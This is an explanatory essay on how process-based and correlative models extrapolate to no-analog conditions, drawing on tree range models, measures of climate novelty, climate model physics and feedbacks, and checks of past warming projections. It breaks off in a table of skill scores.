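# Process-based and correlative models under no-analog conditions: climate, ecology and trained neural networks

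## What separates a process-based model from a correlative one, and what is a no-analog condition?

A process-based model computes an outcome from its causes. A correlative model fits a relation between observed conditions and outcomes without representing what causes the outcomes. Scientists use both to predict things they cannot yet check, such as how far the planet will warm by 2100 or where beech will still grow by then. Many of these predictions concern no-analog conditions, which are conditions, or combinations of conditions, with no close match in the data used to build the model. Ecologists also call these conditions novel, and machine-learning researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

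Most ecologists expect a process-based model to hold up better under no-analog conditions, because a causal relationship should still hold where a coincidental one fails. *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field had assumed this although nobody had really demonstrated it. It is difficult to demonstrate partly because few working models are purely process-based or purely correlative.

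### Two ways to predict where a tree grows

The standard correlative tool in ecology is the species distribution model. An ecologist looks up the climate of each place where people have recorded a species, then fits a statistical relation between climate and presence. The ecologist can then apply that relation to a map of another climate to predict where the species should be able to live. Van der Meersch and colleagues, who study European forest trees, used five methods of this sort, from regression to random forests (which combine the outputs of many decision trees). These methods derive the shape of the relation from the data, without anyone specifying the biological processes that cause a tree to survive or die.

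The same team ran two process-based models. The first, PHENOFIT, uses daily weather to compute when an average adult tree unfolds its leaves, flowers, ripens its fruit and sheds its leaves. It then computes the effects of frost and drought, which depend on timing. Frost, for example, does different damage before and after the leaves open. The model uses these results to calculate survival and reproductive success, from which ecologists infer the species' range. PHENOFIT has about 30 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The second model, CASTANEA, tracks carbon and water through the tree and has about 80 parameters.

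Calibration means setting such numbers from measurements or observations, and the two kinds of model are usually also calibrated differently. A correlative model gets all its numbers from records of where the species lives. For a process-based model, ecologists can measure some numbers directly, such as the frost hardiness of a leaf, and infer others from observations of the process itself, such as the dates when buds open.

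A model interpolates when it predicts for conditions among those in its calibration data, and extrapolates when the conditions are outside them. Transferability is how well a model keeps its accuracy in places or times outside its calibration data. People easily confuse this with how often the model has been used elsewhere. In *Process, correlation and parameter fitting in species distribution models*, Schymanski, Dormann, Cabral and colleagues (2013) responded to critics who had cited 160 papers as evidence that a model called CLIMEX transfers. They checked the first 20 they could easily get that had no authors in common, and found that all 20 applied the model without systematically validating it.

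### A spectrum, and probably two

That exchange grew out of a disagreement about classification. *Correlation and process in species distribution models*, a 2012 review by Dormann, Schymanski and others, had placed the two kinds of model at the ends of a continuum. A purely correlative model uses a formula to link climate directly to presence, while in a purely process-based model the range emerges from processes that the modeller has described using independent ecological knowledge. Two mixed types lie between them. In a fitted process-based model, ecologists estimate some parameters from the same distributions that the model is supposed to predict. A hybrid model starts from a correlative map and adds processes such as dispersal, population growth or competition.

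Kriticos, Le Maitre and Webber objected that the continuum blurred marked differences between models. They wanted three clusters (correlative, process-based, and fitted process-based) and argued that fitted process-based models draw on the strengths of both ends of the continuum. Schymanski and colleagues replied that any fixed set of classes leaves borderline cases, most obviously hybrids. They conceded that more than one axis might help, with one for how explicitly a model represents processes and another for how heavily it relies on distribution data.

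The concession seems right, and work on European trees shows why. Van der Meersch and colleagues ran two versions each of PHENOFIT and CASTANEA. They took the parameters for the "expert" version from measurements, the literature and observations of the processes. They calibrated all the parameters for the "fitted" version on distribution maps, as one does for a correlative model. The two versions had the same equations and differed only in the source of their parameter values, and that difference doesn't fit naturally on a single line from "correlative" to "process-based".

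Combining the two approaches can also introduce errors. Schymanski and colleagues describe a hybrid that adds limits on seed dispersal to a correlative map. The species' present range already reflects those limits, at least in part, so the model may count them twice. Climate models are also hybrids, because they rest on physical laws but contain parameterizations, which are simplified and partly fitted formulas for processes too small for the model's grid.

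### A plant that frost kills

A hypothetical plant dies wherever the winter temperature falls below −10 °C, and nothing else limits where it grows. In the region where it is studied, annual mean temperatures range from −2 to 18 °C, and the annual mean at every site is 15 °C above the winter minimum. The plant therefore grows exactly where the annual mean is at least 5 °C. A correlative model calibrated on annual means reproduces this threshold and correctly predicts where the plant grows throughout the region.

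Suppose a site with a more continental climate has an annual mean of 8 °C and a winter minimum of −14 °C. The correlative rule predicts presence because 8 °C is above 5 °C. A process-based model that includes the frost limit correctly predicts absence, because −14 °C is below −10 °C and the plant dies there.

| Site | Annual mean | Winter minimum | Rule "mean above 5 °C" | Frost limit −10 °C | Frost limit −15 °C | The plant |
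|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study region, mild | 9 °C | −6 °C | present | present | present | lives |
| Study region, cold | 2 °C | −13 °C | absent | absent | present | dies |
| New site | 8 °C | −14 °C | present | absent | present | dies |

One could protest that the ecologist chose a silly variable. Real practitioners try not to: Van der Meersch and colleagues gave their correlative models the minimum temperature of the coldest month precisely because it stands for frost tolerance. Choosing predictors this way brings causal knowledge into a correlative model by the back door, and it helps. But suppose our ecologist supplies both variables and lets the software sort them out. In the study region the winter minimum plus 15 always equals the annual mean, so every rule of the form

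*w* × (annual mean) + (1 − *w*) × (winter minimum + 15) > 5

fits the data perfectly, whatever weight *w* between 0 and 1 one picks. At the new site the left side comes to 1 + 7*w*. With *w* above 4/7 the rule predicts presence, and below it absence. No quantity of further data from the study region would settle the matter, because the two variables never come apart there. Something from outside the region has to do it, such as a freezer experiment.

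The freezer experiment can also go wrong. Suppose a laboratory measures the limit on unusually hardy seedlings and reports −15 °C. The frost model now predicts presence at the new site and fails, as the correlative one does, because its limit is wrong even though its mechanism is right. In this case the ecologist could have caught the error using the study region alone, because a limit of −15 °C also predicts the plant at sites there where it does not grow (the second row of the table). Refitting the limit to the map would bring back −10 °C, and the chance to correct such errors is the reason to fit process-based models to observations.

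A process-based model can also fail at the new site if it is fitted to the map. Suppose another ecologist believes that the plant needs warmth to ripen its seed, builds a model of seed ripening, and fits its one parameter to the map. The fit gives a required annual mean of 5 °C and reproduces the map without error. The model has a mechanism, in that its author can explain every line causally, but at the new site it fails exactly as the correlative rule does. Schymanski and colleagues warn that fitted process-based models may create an "illusion of predictive power". If the model's structure and independent knowledge do not constrain the result enough, fitting can cause the same problems in extrapolation as a purely correlative method. They quote two atmospheric scientists, Randall and Wielicki, who wrote in 1997: "Tuning is bad empiricism. Calibration is bad empiricism with a bag over its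 head." Their objection is that tuning artificially prevents a model from giving a bad result, which is the most useful thing a comparison with measurements can reveal.

So a mechanism helps under no-analog conditions if it is the right one and has been measured correctly. A good fit to the calibration data does not show that the mechanism is right or that the measurement is correct.

### New values and new combinations

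The site in the example has a new combination of temperatures, although its annual mean of 8 °C and winter minimum of −14 °C are each ordinary in the study region. A more obvious kind of novelty occurs when a single variable leaves its observed range, as when a summer is hotter than any on record. New combinations have occurred before, and past plant communities with no modern match are one trace of them.

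The distinction matters because the common safeguards deal only with single variables. MaxEnt, a widely used program for species distribution models, handles extrapolation by "clamping", which treats any value beyond the calibration range as if it were the nearest value inside. Fitzpatrick and Hargrove (2009), in *The projection of species distribution models and the problem of non-analog climate*, point out that clamping variables one at a time can miss new combinations. At the invented site, each variable is within its calibration range, so clamping does not change the wrong prediction.

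They also argue that, besides "present" and "absent", a model should be able to output "no prediction possible" where conditions have no analog in the calibration data. To find such places, they propose treating the entire calibration region as a species that is present everywhere inside its borders and projecting its distribution, which requires no new software. Wherever the model predicts "absent", the environment is unlike anything in the calibration region, so a forecast for the real species has no support there.

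They tried this on the Caspian Sea, which has exchanged many species with the North American Great Lakes. In six variables from satellite data, most of Lake Erie and several near-shore areas resemble some part of the Caspian. The interior of Lake Superior resembles none of it, so a model calibrated on a Caspian species has no basis for predictions there. They did the same for the plant-rich southwest of Australia in 2080. Prediction remained possible for most of the area under one climate scenario, but for less than half of it under a hotter one.

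In the Australian case, some of the climate that counted as non-analog was the climate of the neighbouring arid interior spreading into the calibration region. It was new to that region but already existed a few hundred kilometres away. Fitzpatrick and Hargrove note that a larger calibration region would solve this problem, but that no enlargement helps if the future climate exists nowhere on Earth today. Calling a climate "novel" therefore requires stating whether it is being compared with the conditions the model was built on or with the whole present world.

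The area with conditions outside a model's calibration data can be much larger than the area with a climate that is new altogether. *Ensemble Niche Modelling Projects Net Suitability Gain and Eastward Range Expansion* (2026), on the spread of the Namaqua dove into Anatolia, classes about 78 per cent of the projection area as non-analog on average, and roughly 85 per cent under the highest emissions at the end of the century. These figures reflect the model's calibration data as much as the future of Anatolia, so they don't mean that four-fifths of the region will have a climate unknown to science. The non-analog share still matters because the largest projected gains for the dove coincide with the highest shares. The study therefore stands by the direction of the change but treats its size as illustrative.

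### Measuring how novel a climate is

The simplest measure is a range check. A common version, misleadingly named the "multivariate environmental similarity surface" (MESS), compares each variable at a site with that variable's range in the calibration data and keeps only the worst score. A negative score means that at least one variable is out of range, and it gives the overshoot as a percentage of the range. In the invented region, winter minima span 20 °C, from −17 to 3 °C, so a minimum of −25 °C scores −40. *Predicting Potential Habitats of the Endangered Mangrove Species Acanthus ebracteatus* (2025) applies the check to a stretch of the Chinese coast, where the average score is about −5 under low emissions and about −20 under very high emissions. A range check shows which variable is out of range, but it can't detect new combinations of values that are each within range, so the invented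 site passes.

Catching combinations takes a distance that accounts for how variables move together. Standardised Euclidean distance does not. It divides the difference in each variable by that variable's usual variation, then squares, adds and takes the root:

D = √[ Σ (xₖ − yₖ)² / sₖ² ]

where x and y are the two climates and sₖ is the standard deviation of variable k. Mahalanobis distance replaces the separate standard deviations with the full covariance matrix S, which also records the correlations:

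D = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

with μ the average climate of the reference data.

In the invented region, let annual means average 8 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. To keep the Mahalanobis distance finite, let the gap between annual mean and winter minimum vary independently of the annual mean, with an average of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The new site, with an annual mean of 8 °C and a winter minimum of −14 °C, is then only 1.4 units from the regional average in standardised Euclidean distance. A warm site with the usual 15 °C gap, at 18 and 3 °C, is twice as far away, at 2.8 units. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order, putting the warm site at 2 and the new site at 7, because the new site's gap of 22 °C is seven standard deviations above average.

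*A closer look at novel climates* makes this change to an earlier global analysis and expresses the result in standard deviations, on a scale called sigma dissimilarity. Its high-resolution analysis of North America finds novel climates in low-lying ground at all latitudes, as well as along the continent's warm southern margin and in the western Arctic. They occur in 80 per cent of ecoregions under moderate emissions and 99 per cent under very high ones. *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean* (2021) uses the same scale for seawater and counts values above 4 sigma as extreme. It projects extreme novelty by 2100 for 10.3 per cent of the sea surface under moderate emissions and 81.9 per cent under very high ones.

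Both distances place one site at a time. A third approach compares whole periods. Van der Meersch and colleagues treat the climate of Europe in a given period as a cloud of points, whose axes summarise seasonal temperature and rainfall, and estimate the volume that the cloud fills, its climate hypervolume. For two hypervolumes A and B the dissimilarity is

1 − 2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)

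which is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they do not touch. On this measure they put Europe at the end of this century at roughly 0.45 to 0.55 from the twentieth century. If the two clouds were equally large, they would share about half their volume. The score has the drawback of being a single number for a continent, and gives no hint of which sites have left the cloud.

All of these measures depend on which variables are included. For example, a future site could match a present one in every season's temperature and rainfall but still differ in carbon dioxide, which affects plant growth directly.

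### How much land will have a climate with no analog?

Most later work refers back to Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach (2007), *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD*, which measured the difference between climates as standardised Euclidean distance and searched the whole world for the closest matches. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Climate-Dissimilarity Dataset* defines the novelty of a place as the distance from its late twenty-first-century climate to the closest twentieth-century climate in the world. Searching for the closest future match to each present climate shows which climates disappear. Under a high-emission scenario, Williams and colleagues projected novel climates on 12 to 39 per cent of the land surface by 2100 and disappearing ones on 10 to 48 per cent. Under a low-emission scenario, both figures were 4 to 20 per cent. The risk of novelty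 rose when they limited the search to 500 kilometres, which they did because tree species are unlikely to reach a matching climate on another continent.

Dahinden, Fischer and Knutti (2017), in *Limiting the risks of novel and disappearing climates*, used 35 global climate models to look for future local climates with no present-day match. Their full article, *Future local climate unlike currently observed anywhere* (2017), requires the seasonal cycles of both temperature and rainfall to match, and many places then have no good analog anywhere. Carbon Brief's *Tropics to see ‘unprecedented’ climates under future warming* puts the share of land affected at about 15 per cent at 1.5 °C of warming, 21 per cent at 2 °C, and 34 to 44 per cent at 4 °C. Most of this land is in the tropics and subtropics. These places are already hot, so few warmer places could match their future climate, and their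 temperatures vary little from year to year, so modest warming soon takes them outside their normal range.

More recent studies examine whether a climate that is novel by physical measurements is also novel for organisms, and their estimates vary widely. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* (2026) finds novel conditions for plants on 53 per cent of Britain under low emissions and 89 per cent under very high emissions. For birds, the figures are 7 and 32 per cent under the same scenarios.

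*Reassessment of the risks of climate change for terrestrial ecosystems* (2024) gives the lowest global estimate, with no-analog conditions on only 0.3 to 2.2 per cent of land by 2070. It describes each climate by the forms of plant growth it can support. Parts of the Sahara will have temperatures found nowhere today, but they will remain as unsuitable for plants as they are now. Much of the Amazon counts as novel in temperature and rainfall, yet the mix of plants it could support already exists in the Cerrado, the savanna to its south. The low estimate is only partly reassuring, because translating climate into plant growth requires a model of how plants respond to climate, and that model is itself extrapolating for the Sahara and the Amazon.

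## Why should physical laws hold at greenhouse gas levels nobody has observed?

Most estimates of how much land will have a novel climate start from a climate model, so climate modelers have to extrapolate before ecologists do. Nobody has measured the temperature of an Earth with twice the carbon dioxide it had in 1750, so climate scientists compute the warming from physical laws tested in other settings. How much we can trust the result depends on how much of the calculation consists of such laws.

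### What a climate model solves

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and uses three conservation laws to compute the flows of air, water and heat between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* gives typical figures for the atmosphere: cells about 100 kilometres across, some 50 layers, and a time step of 10 to 30 minutes.

Mass neither appears nor vanishes, so the density ρ of the air in a cell changes only through what the wind u carries in or out:

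∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu)

Momentum follows Newton's second law. Pressure differences push the air, the planet's rotation Ω deflects it, gravity g pulls it down and friction F slows it:

du/dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × u + g + F

Energy conservation fixes the temperature. Air warms when the pressure on it rises and when it receives heat Q:

cₚ dT/dt = (1/ρ) dp/dt + Q

Here cₚ is the heat that warms a kilogram of air by one degree at constant pressure.

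Part of Q comes from radiation, which carbon dioxide affects. The model calculates how sunlight and infrared radiation pass through the layers of the atmosphere. Each gas absorbs at its own wavelengths, and each layer emits according to its temperature. Extra carbon dioxide makes the air more opaque at some infrared wavelengths, so the radiation that escapes to space at those wavelengths comes from higher up. The air there is colder and emits less, so Earth loses less energy than it receives.

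Q also includes the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives the maximum vapour that air can hold at each temperature. At ordinary surface temperatures, this maximum rises by six or seven per cent per degree.

Physicists tested all of this without climate records. *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, a 2005 essay by the climate theorist Isaac Held, uses the radiation code as its example of a well-tested component. Climate models group wavelengths into broad bands to save time. Modellers check the result against "line-by-line" calculations, which treat each absorption line separately and are based on laboratory measurements and field campaigns. When a laboratory revises the absorption data, the correction eventually reaches the climate models.

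The evidence for the flow equations comes from fluid dynamics, including experiments with rotating pans of fluid that researchers used as model atmospheres before they had computers. Weather forecasting also tests the equations every day, and Hargreaves and Annan (2014) point out in *Can we trust climate models?* that models built on the same principles have produced strong and improving forecasts for decades. Researchers can test the Clausius–Clapeyron relation with only a closed vessel of water, a thermometer and a pressure gauge.

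These tests cover only part of the model. Held makes his claim about radiation only for clear sky. The model also solves the flow equations approximately, and it needs parameterizations for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as most clouds.

### The energy balance for doubled carbon dioxide

We can estimate the global warming from doubled carbon dioxide without a supercomputer, because over the long run Earth must radiate as much energy as it absorbs. The values below come from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

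They put the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre (W/m²). Earth gains that much more energy than it loses, and it warms until the imbalance is gone. The eventual warming is

ΔT = −ΔF / α

where ΔF is the forcing and α is the net feedback parameter, the change in Earth's energy balance per degree of warming. A negative α means that a warmer Earth loses more energy, which lets it settle at a new temperature.

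α is negative mainly because warmer bodies radiate more, which is called the Planck response. A surface at temperature T emits σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, so each extra degree adds about 4σT³, or 5.4 W/m² at Earth's average of 288 kelvin (15 °C). The atmosphere traps about 40 per cent of what the surface emits, so about 3.3 W/m² per degree escapes to space. More careful calculations give 3.22, with a very likely range of 3.0 to 3.4. Without any other response, doubled carbon dioxide would therefore warm Earth by 3.93 / 3.22 = 1.2 °C.

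The other feedbacks change α. Each row of the table adds one of them to the rows above, and the last column gives the warming for the running total.

| Added to the calculation | Central value (W/m² per °C) | Very likely range | Running total | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | −3.22 | 1.2 °C |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | −1.92 | 2.0 °C |
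| Surface reflectivity | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | −1.57 | 2.5 °C |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | −1.15 | 3.4 °C |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | −1.16 | 3.4 °C |

Warmer air contains more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that causes further warming. This feedback alone is 1.77 in climate models and 1.85 in satellite observations. Changes in the lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height, offset part of it. In the tropics, rising moist air releases more heat aloft as the climate warms, so the upper air warms more than the surface and radiates more to space. Forster and colleagues assess the water vapour and lapse rate feedbacks together because they depend on each other. The surface reflectivity feedback arises because melting snow and sea ice uncover darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight.

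The cloud feedback is only a third as large as the water-vapour feedback, yet its row adds 0.9 °C and the water-vapour row adds 0.8 °C. This is because the warming is calculated by dividing by α, so a change of the same size in α has a larger effect once other feedbacks have brought α closer to zero.

The same effect makes the uncertainty about clouds matter so much. Moving the cloud feedback from the low end of its range to the high end, with everything else at its central value, changes α from −1.68 to −0.64 and raises the warming from 2.3 to 6.1 °C. Varying the water vapour and lapse rate feedback in the same way gives only 2.9 to 4.1 °C, and varying the forcing gives 3.0 to 3.8 °C.

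The calculation that gives 6.1 °C uses only one kind of evidence, so it isn't a forecast. Forster and colleagues also use the instrumental record, past climates, and relations found across models between climate sensitivity and quantities that can be observed. Together, all these kinds of evidence give a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

### Manabe and Wetherald's column of air

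Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published the first sound version of this calculation in 1967, representing the whole atmosphere as a single column of air. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, argue that the calculation succeeded because it combined three ingredients that earlier researchers had used only separately or in part.

The model calculated radiation in detail, using laboratory data for water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone. It handled convection, the rising of warm air, with a very simple rule. Whenever the temperature in the column fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the model mixed heat upwards until the drop was no longer that steep. It also held relative humidity fixed, so the amount of water vapour in the lower atmosphere rose and fell with temperature. The model ran until the energy entering at the top of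 the column matched the energy leaving.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021) reports that, in their calculations, raising carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by 2.36 °C, and lowering it to 150 cooled the surface by 2.28 °C. Doubling carbon dioxide also cooled the upper atmosphere, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed the atmosphere at every height. Satellites and other instruments have since recorded that cooling, although ozone loss caused part of it.

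The IPCC values allow a rough check on the 2.36 °C. Manabe and Wetherald kept clouds, surface reflectivity and the lapse rate fixed, so only the Planck response and the feedback from extra water vapour at constant relative humidity apply. Forster and colleagues put the vapour feedback at 1.36, which makes α −1.86 and the warming 2.1 °C, so the 1967 figure was somewhat high. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that its radiation calculation contained errors, which Manabe later corrected. Those errors made up for the missing cloud and surface feedbacks, so Manabe and Wetherald's estimate for a cloudless sky was close to today's 3 °C partly by luck.

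Earlier attempts show that good radiation physics wasn't enough. Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* that in 1963 Fritz Möller found the computed warming depended so heavily on his assumptions that the carbon dioxide theory of climate change "becomes very questionable". Möller had treated radiation realistically and included the water-vapour feedback. His mistake was to balance energy at the surface and ignore how convection would respond. If the ground warms relative to the air above it, far more heat flows into the air, so the ground and lower atmosphere have to warm together. Jeevanjee and colleagues estimate that this coupling is about ten times as strong as the response at the top of the atmosphere.

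E. O. Hulburt had already included convection in 1931 and found a warming of several degrees. According to the American Institute of Physics, nobody took notice. His radiation data were also too crude for a reliable answer. A model with correct laws can still extrapolate badly if it leaves out an important process, as the seed-ripening model in the frost example did when it left out frost.

### Familiar air in an unfamiliar climate

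Suppose that in 2090 a town in northern France has July afternoons of 28 °C, compared with 25 °C now, and winters like those of another region. Its seasonal cycle may match no place on Earth today, so a species distribution model calibrated on seasonal averages would have to extrapolate. But air at 28 °C with the same pressure and humidity is common further south today, and weather balloons have measured it many times. A climate model computes how the air in each grid cell changes over the next half hour. For most cells and most half hours, that air is in a state that has already been observed, so a climate with no analog today can still consist almost entirely of familiar weather.

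Some local conditions will be new, such as the hottest afternoons in the tropics, but laboratories have measured water vapour at temperatures far above any the weather will reach. Doubling carbon dioxide from its 1750 level gives about 560 parts per million, far below the roughly 40,000 in the air people breathe out, and spectroscopists can fill a tube with any concentration they need to study.

The Clausius–Clapeyron relation transfers to new conditions because it depends on the properties of water, which are the same everywhere and will be the same in 2100. The rule from the frost example did not transfer because it depended on a coincidence in one region.

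No law requires relative humidity to stay fixed. Manabe and Wetherald defended the assumption by pointing out that relative humidity changes only modestly between winter and summer, even though temperatures change a great deal. Jeevanjee and colleagues add that if the climate cooled, the amount of vapour would have to fall, because some air would otherwise contain more than it can hold. It would be odd to assume that vapour falls with cooling but does not rise with warming, because that would make today's climate a special point. They call this reasoning the "Copernican principle". Simulations that compute convection explicitly have since supported the assumption of fixed relative humidity, as have observations after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991.

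Seasonal changes also help test how well climate models project the response of snow to long-term warming. Models in which snow cover responds strongly to spring warmth also tend to have a strong snow feedback over a century. Forster and colleagues report that keeping only the eight models with a realistic seasonal response halves the spread in the estimated feedback from northern snow. A similar relation exists for Arctic sea ice, but it weakens after the middle of this century.

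Judith Curry (2010), an atmospheric scientist, summarises a 2007 paper's more sceptical conclusion that it is impossible to calibrate a model for a future climate, or to confirm that its forecast is useful, because the system has not been in that state before. This is correct about the assembled model but applies less to its components, since nobody calibrates the absorption of infrared light on any climate. Curry's summary also lists physical understanding, tests of internal consistency and simulations of past climates as sources of confidence.

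Hargreaves and Annan ask why nobody has built a rival model on different physics that reproduces today's climate and then warms very little. Scientists have a strong incentive to try, because a successful new formulation would carry its inventor's name for years. Yet all existing climate models use the same principles of fluid dynamics, thermodynamics and radiation. They take the lack of credible alternatives as evidence that such alternatives don't work, but admit that social pressure and shared computer code could also explain it, and that nobody has found a good way to tell. Given the laboratory evidence, I don't think social pressure and shared code are a serious explanation for the agreement on basic laws, but they could well explain agreement on parts of the models that nobody has tested in a laboratory.

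### Clouds, vegetation and ice sheets

The argument from familiar air is of little help with clouds. Most future clouds will probably resemble clouds that exist somewhere now, but the energy balance depends on how many there are of each kind and where they are, which the state of the air in one place does not determine. Because the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide is less than 2 per cent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, even a change in cloud cover too small to spoil a weather forecast can alter the warming over a century.

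Some cloud feedbacks can almost be derived from physics. As the lower atmosphere warms and deepens, the tops of high tropical clouds rise and stay at about the same temperature. They therefore radiate no more to space than before, although the surface below is warmer. Forster and colleagues have high confidence in this feedback, which they estimate at +0.22 ± 0.12 (here and below, ± denotes one standard deviation).

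Low clouds over the subtropical oceans are harder to assess, because warming affects them in two opposite ways. A warmer sea surface increases the mixing of dry air into the cloud tops and thins them. A stronger layer of warm air above the clouds traps moisture beneath it and preserves the clouds. Researchers estimate each effect from how cloud cover varies between seasons and years, then apply the estimates to the expected warming. This is a correlative step inside a process-based assessment. It works only if the two influences vary separately in today's record, which the two temperatures in the frost example did not. Detailed simulations of small patches of cloud provide a separate check and give a positive feedback. The assessed feedback is +0.2 ± 0.16.

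The largest uncertainty concerns anvil clouds, the broad sheets that spread from the tops of tropical storms. Warming seems to reduce their area, so they let more infrared radiation escape but also reflect less sunlight. Forster and colleagues put the net effect at −0.15 ± 0.2, with low confidence. Anvil clouds account for about two-fifths of the total variance, calculated by squaring and adding the standard deviations for all seven cloud types. Finer grids haven't removed this uncertainty because even simulations that compute individual storms need simplified formulas for droplets, ice crystals and turbulence.

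Spectroscopy accounts for only part of the 3.93 W/m² forcing, which also includes rapid adjustments that follow the rise in carbon dioxide before the surface warms. One of these is the response of plants, which change how wide the pores in their leaves open.

Plants also respond to the warming itself. Forest spreads into tundra, for example, and dark trees absorb more sunlight than snow-covered ground. In models, the resulting feedback ranges from about zero to +0.13, whereas a reconstruction of vegetation from a warm period about three million years ago suggests +0.3. The assessed central value is +0.15. Chemical feedbacks, which involve methane, ozone, dust and other substances, come to −0.16. The −0.01 in the table is the sum of these two poorly known numbers, so it doesn't show that either effect is small. Hargreaves and Annan likewise find less agreement about underlying principles in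 the biological parts of climate models than in the physical ones.

The table leaves out the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which take thousands of years to adjust. Over several centuries, their meltwater probably reduces surface warming slightly by changing ocean circulation. Over millennia, the loss of bright ice very likely adds to the warming. Forster and colleagues find too little evidence to say how large either effect is or when the second begins to outweigh the first. Familiar local conditions help little here because the result depends on the shape and history of a whole ice sheet.

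### The feedback parameter is not a law

The formula ΔT = −ΔF / α treats α as a constant, but α summarises many processes in a particular climate. Forster and colleagues have high confidence that α moves closer to zero as Earth warms, mainly because the water-vapour and cloud feedbacks strengthen. The snow and ice feedback weakens as less remains to melt, which partly offsets this change. In one comparison, sensitivity increased as the climate warmed in seven of ten recent climate models. A calculation with today's α would then underestimate the response to a very large forcing, even if every underlying law were correct.

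The pattern of warming also matters, because clouds respond to local conditions. Two worlds with the same average temperature can radiate different amounts of energy if different oceans have warmed. This makes it unreliable to extrapolate correlatively, by scaling up the warming and forcing observed since the nineteenth century. Forster and colleagues expect the pattern to change over the coming decades in a way that amplifies warming. They conclude that the instrumental record gives a firm lower limit on climate sensitivity but cannot by itself give an upper one.

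A full climate model can represent such changes because it recomputes radiation, humidity and clouds as the climate warms, but it is hard to find out why the model gives the answer it does. Held argues that this requires a hierarchy of models, from very simple to highly detailed, so that researchers can add or remove one source of complexity at a time. He compares this approach with biology, where researchers learned a great deal about humans by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice. Climate scientists have no natural series of simpler climates to study, so they have to build their own.

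Held's reason is partly practical. Where researchers can test a component separately, as with clear-sky radiation, they can improve it without understanding the whole model. They had no agreed formulation for convection, and Held described model development as "engineering, or even tinkering". Comparing two complex models does not solve the problem, because they differ in too many ways at once.

He illustrates this with an idealised planet that has a uniform surface, no clouds and very simple radiation. Dargan Frierson and colleagues simulated it with three different formulas for convection, keeping the other equations the same. The tropical rain belt had a distinctly different structure each time. All three runs obeyed the same conservation laws, so those laws could not have determined where the rain fell. The global warming from carbon dioxide is easier to trace, because a model of a single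 column of air reproduces much of it.

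## How have climate models done when tested under conditions they were not built on?

A climate model can have correct physics in its parts and still be wrong as a whole, as Frierson's rain belts show. The usual check on the whole is a hindcast, in which modellers run the model on past conditions and compare the result with the historical record. A hindcast of the twentieth century is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers may have had that record in mind when they set the model's adjustable numbers. Old forecasts are useful because modellers could not have adjusted their models to match temperatures that nobody had measured yet.

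### Old forecasts and the warming that followed

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found 17 projections of global temperature that were detailed enough to check. Fourteen came from eleven papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the first three IPCC reports. The team compared each projection with the observed warming from its year of publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner.

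Carbon dioxide rose from about 325 to just over 405 parts per million in that time, so the early modellers were projecting the climate under conditions beyond any in the instrumental record. They also had no warming trend to extend. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, so a correlative forecast from the temperature record would hardly have predicted rapid warming.

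A modeller can get the physics right and still miss the temperature by guessing wrong about future emissions. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, of warming per unit of forcing. They expressed it as an implied transient climate response, which is roughly the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled, while the ocean is still catching up:

implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

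Here F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which the team set at 3.7 W/m², ΔT is the warming over the period, and ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing. A model that warms by 0.5 °C while its forcing rises by 1 W/m² has an implied response of 1.85 °C. The team calculated the same quantity for the real world and called a projection consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two values included zero.

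Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed temperatures, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent with observations of warming per unit of forcing.

The best-known case is the set of projections that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988. In his middle scenario, B, the world warmed about 54 per cent more than it did in reality. But the forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so his model produced about a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

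Readers may be suspicious of a correction that turns failures into successes, but this one also makes some projections look worse. The table gives the team's skill scores for a few projections. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than a forecast of no change.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
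| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

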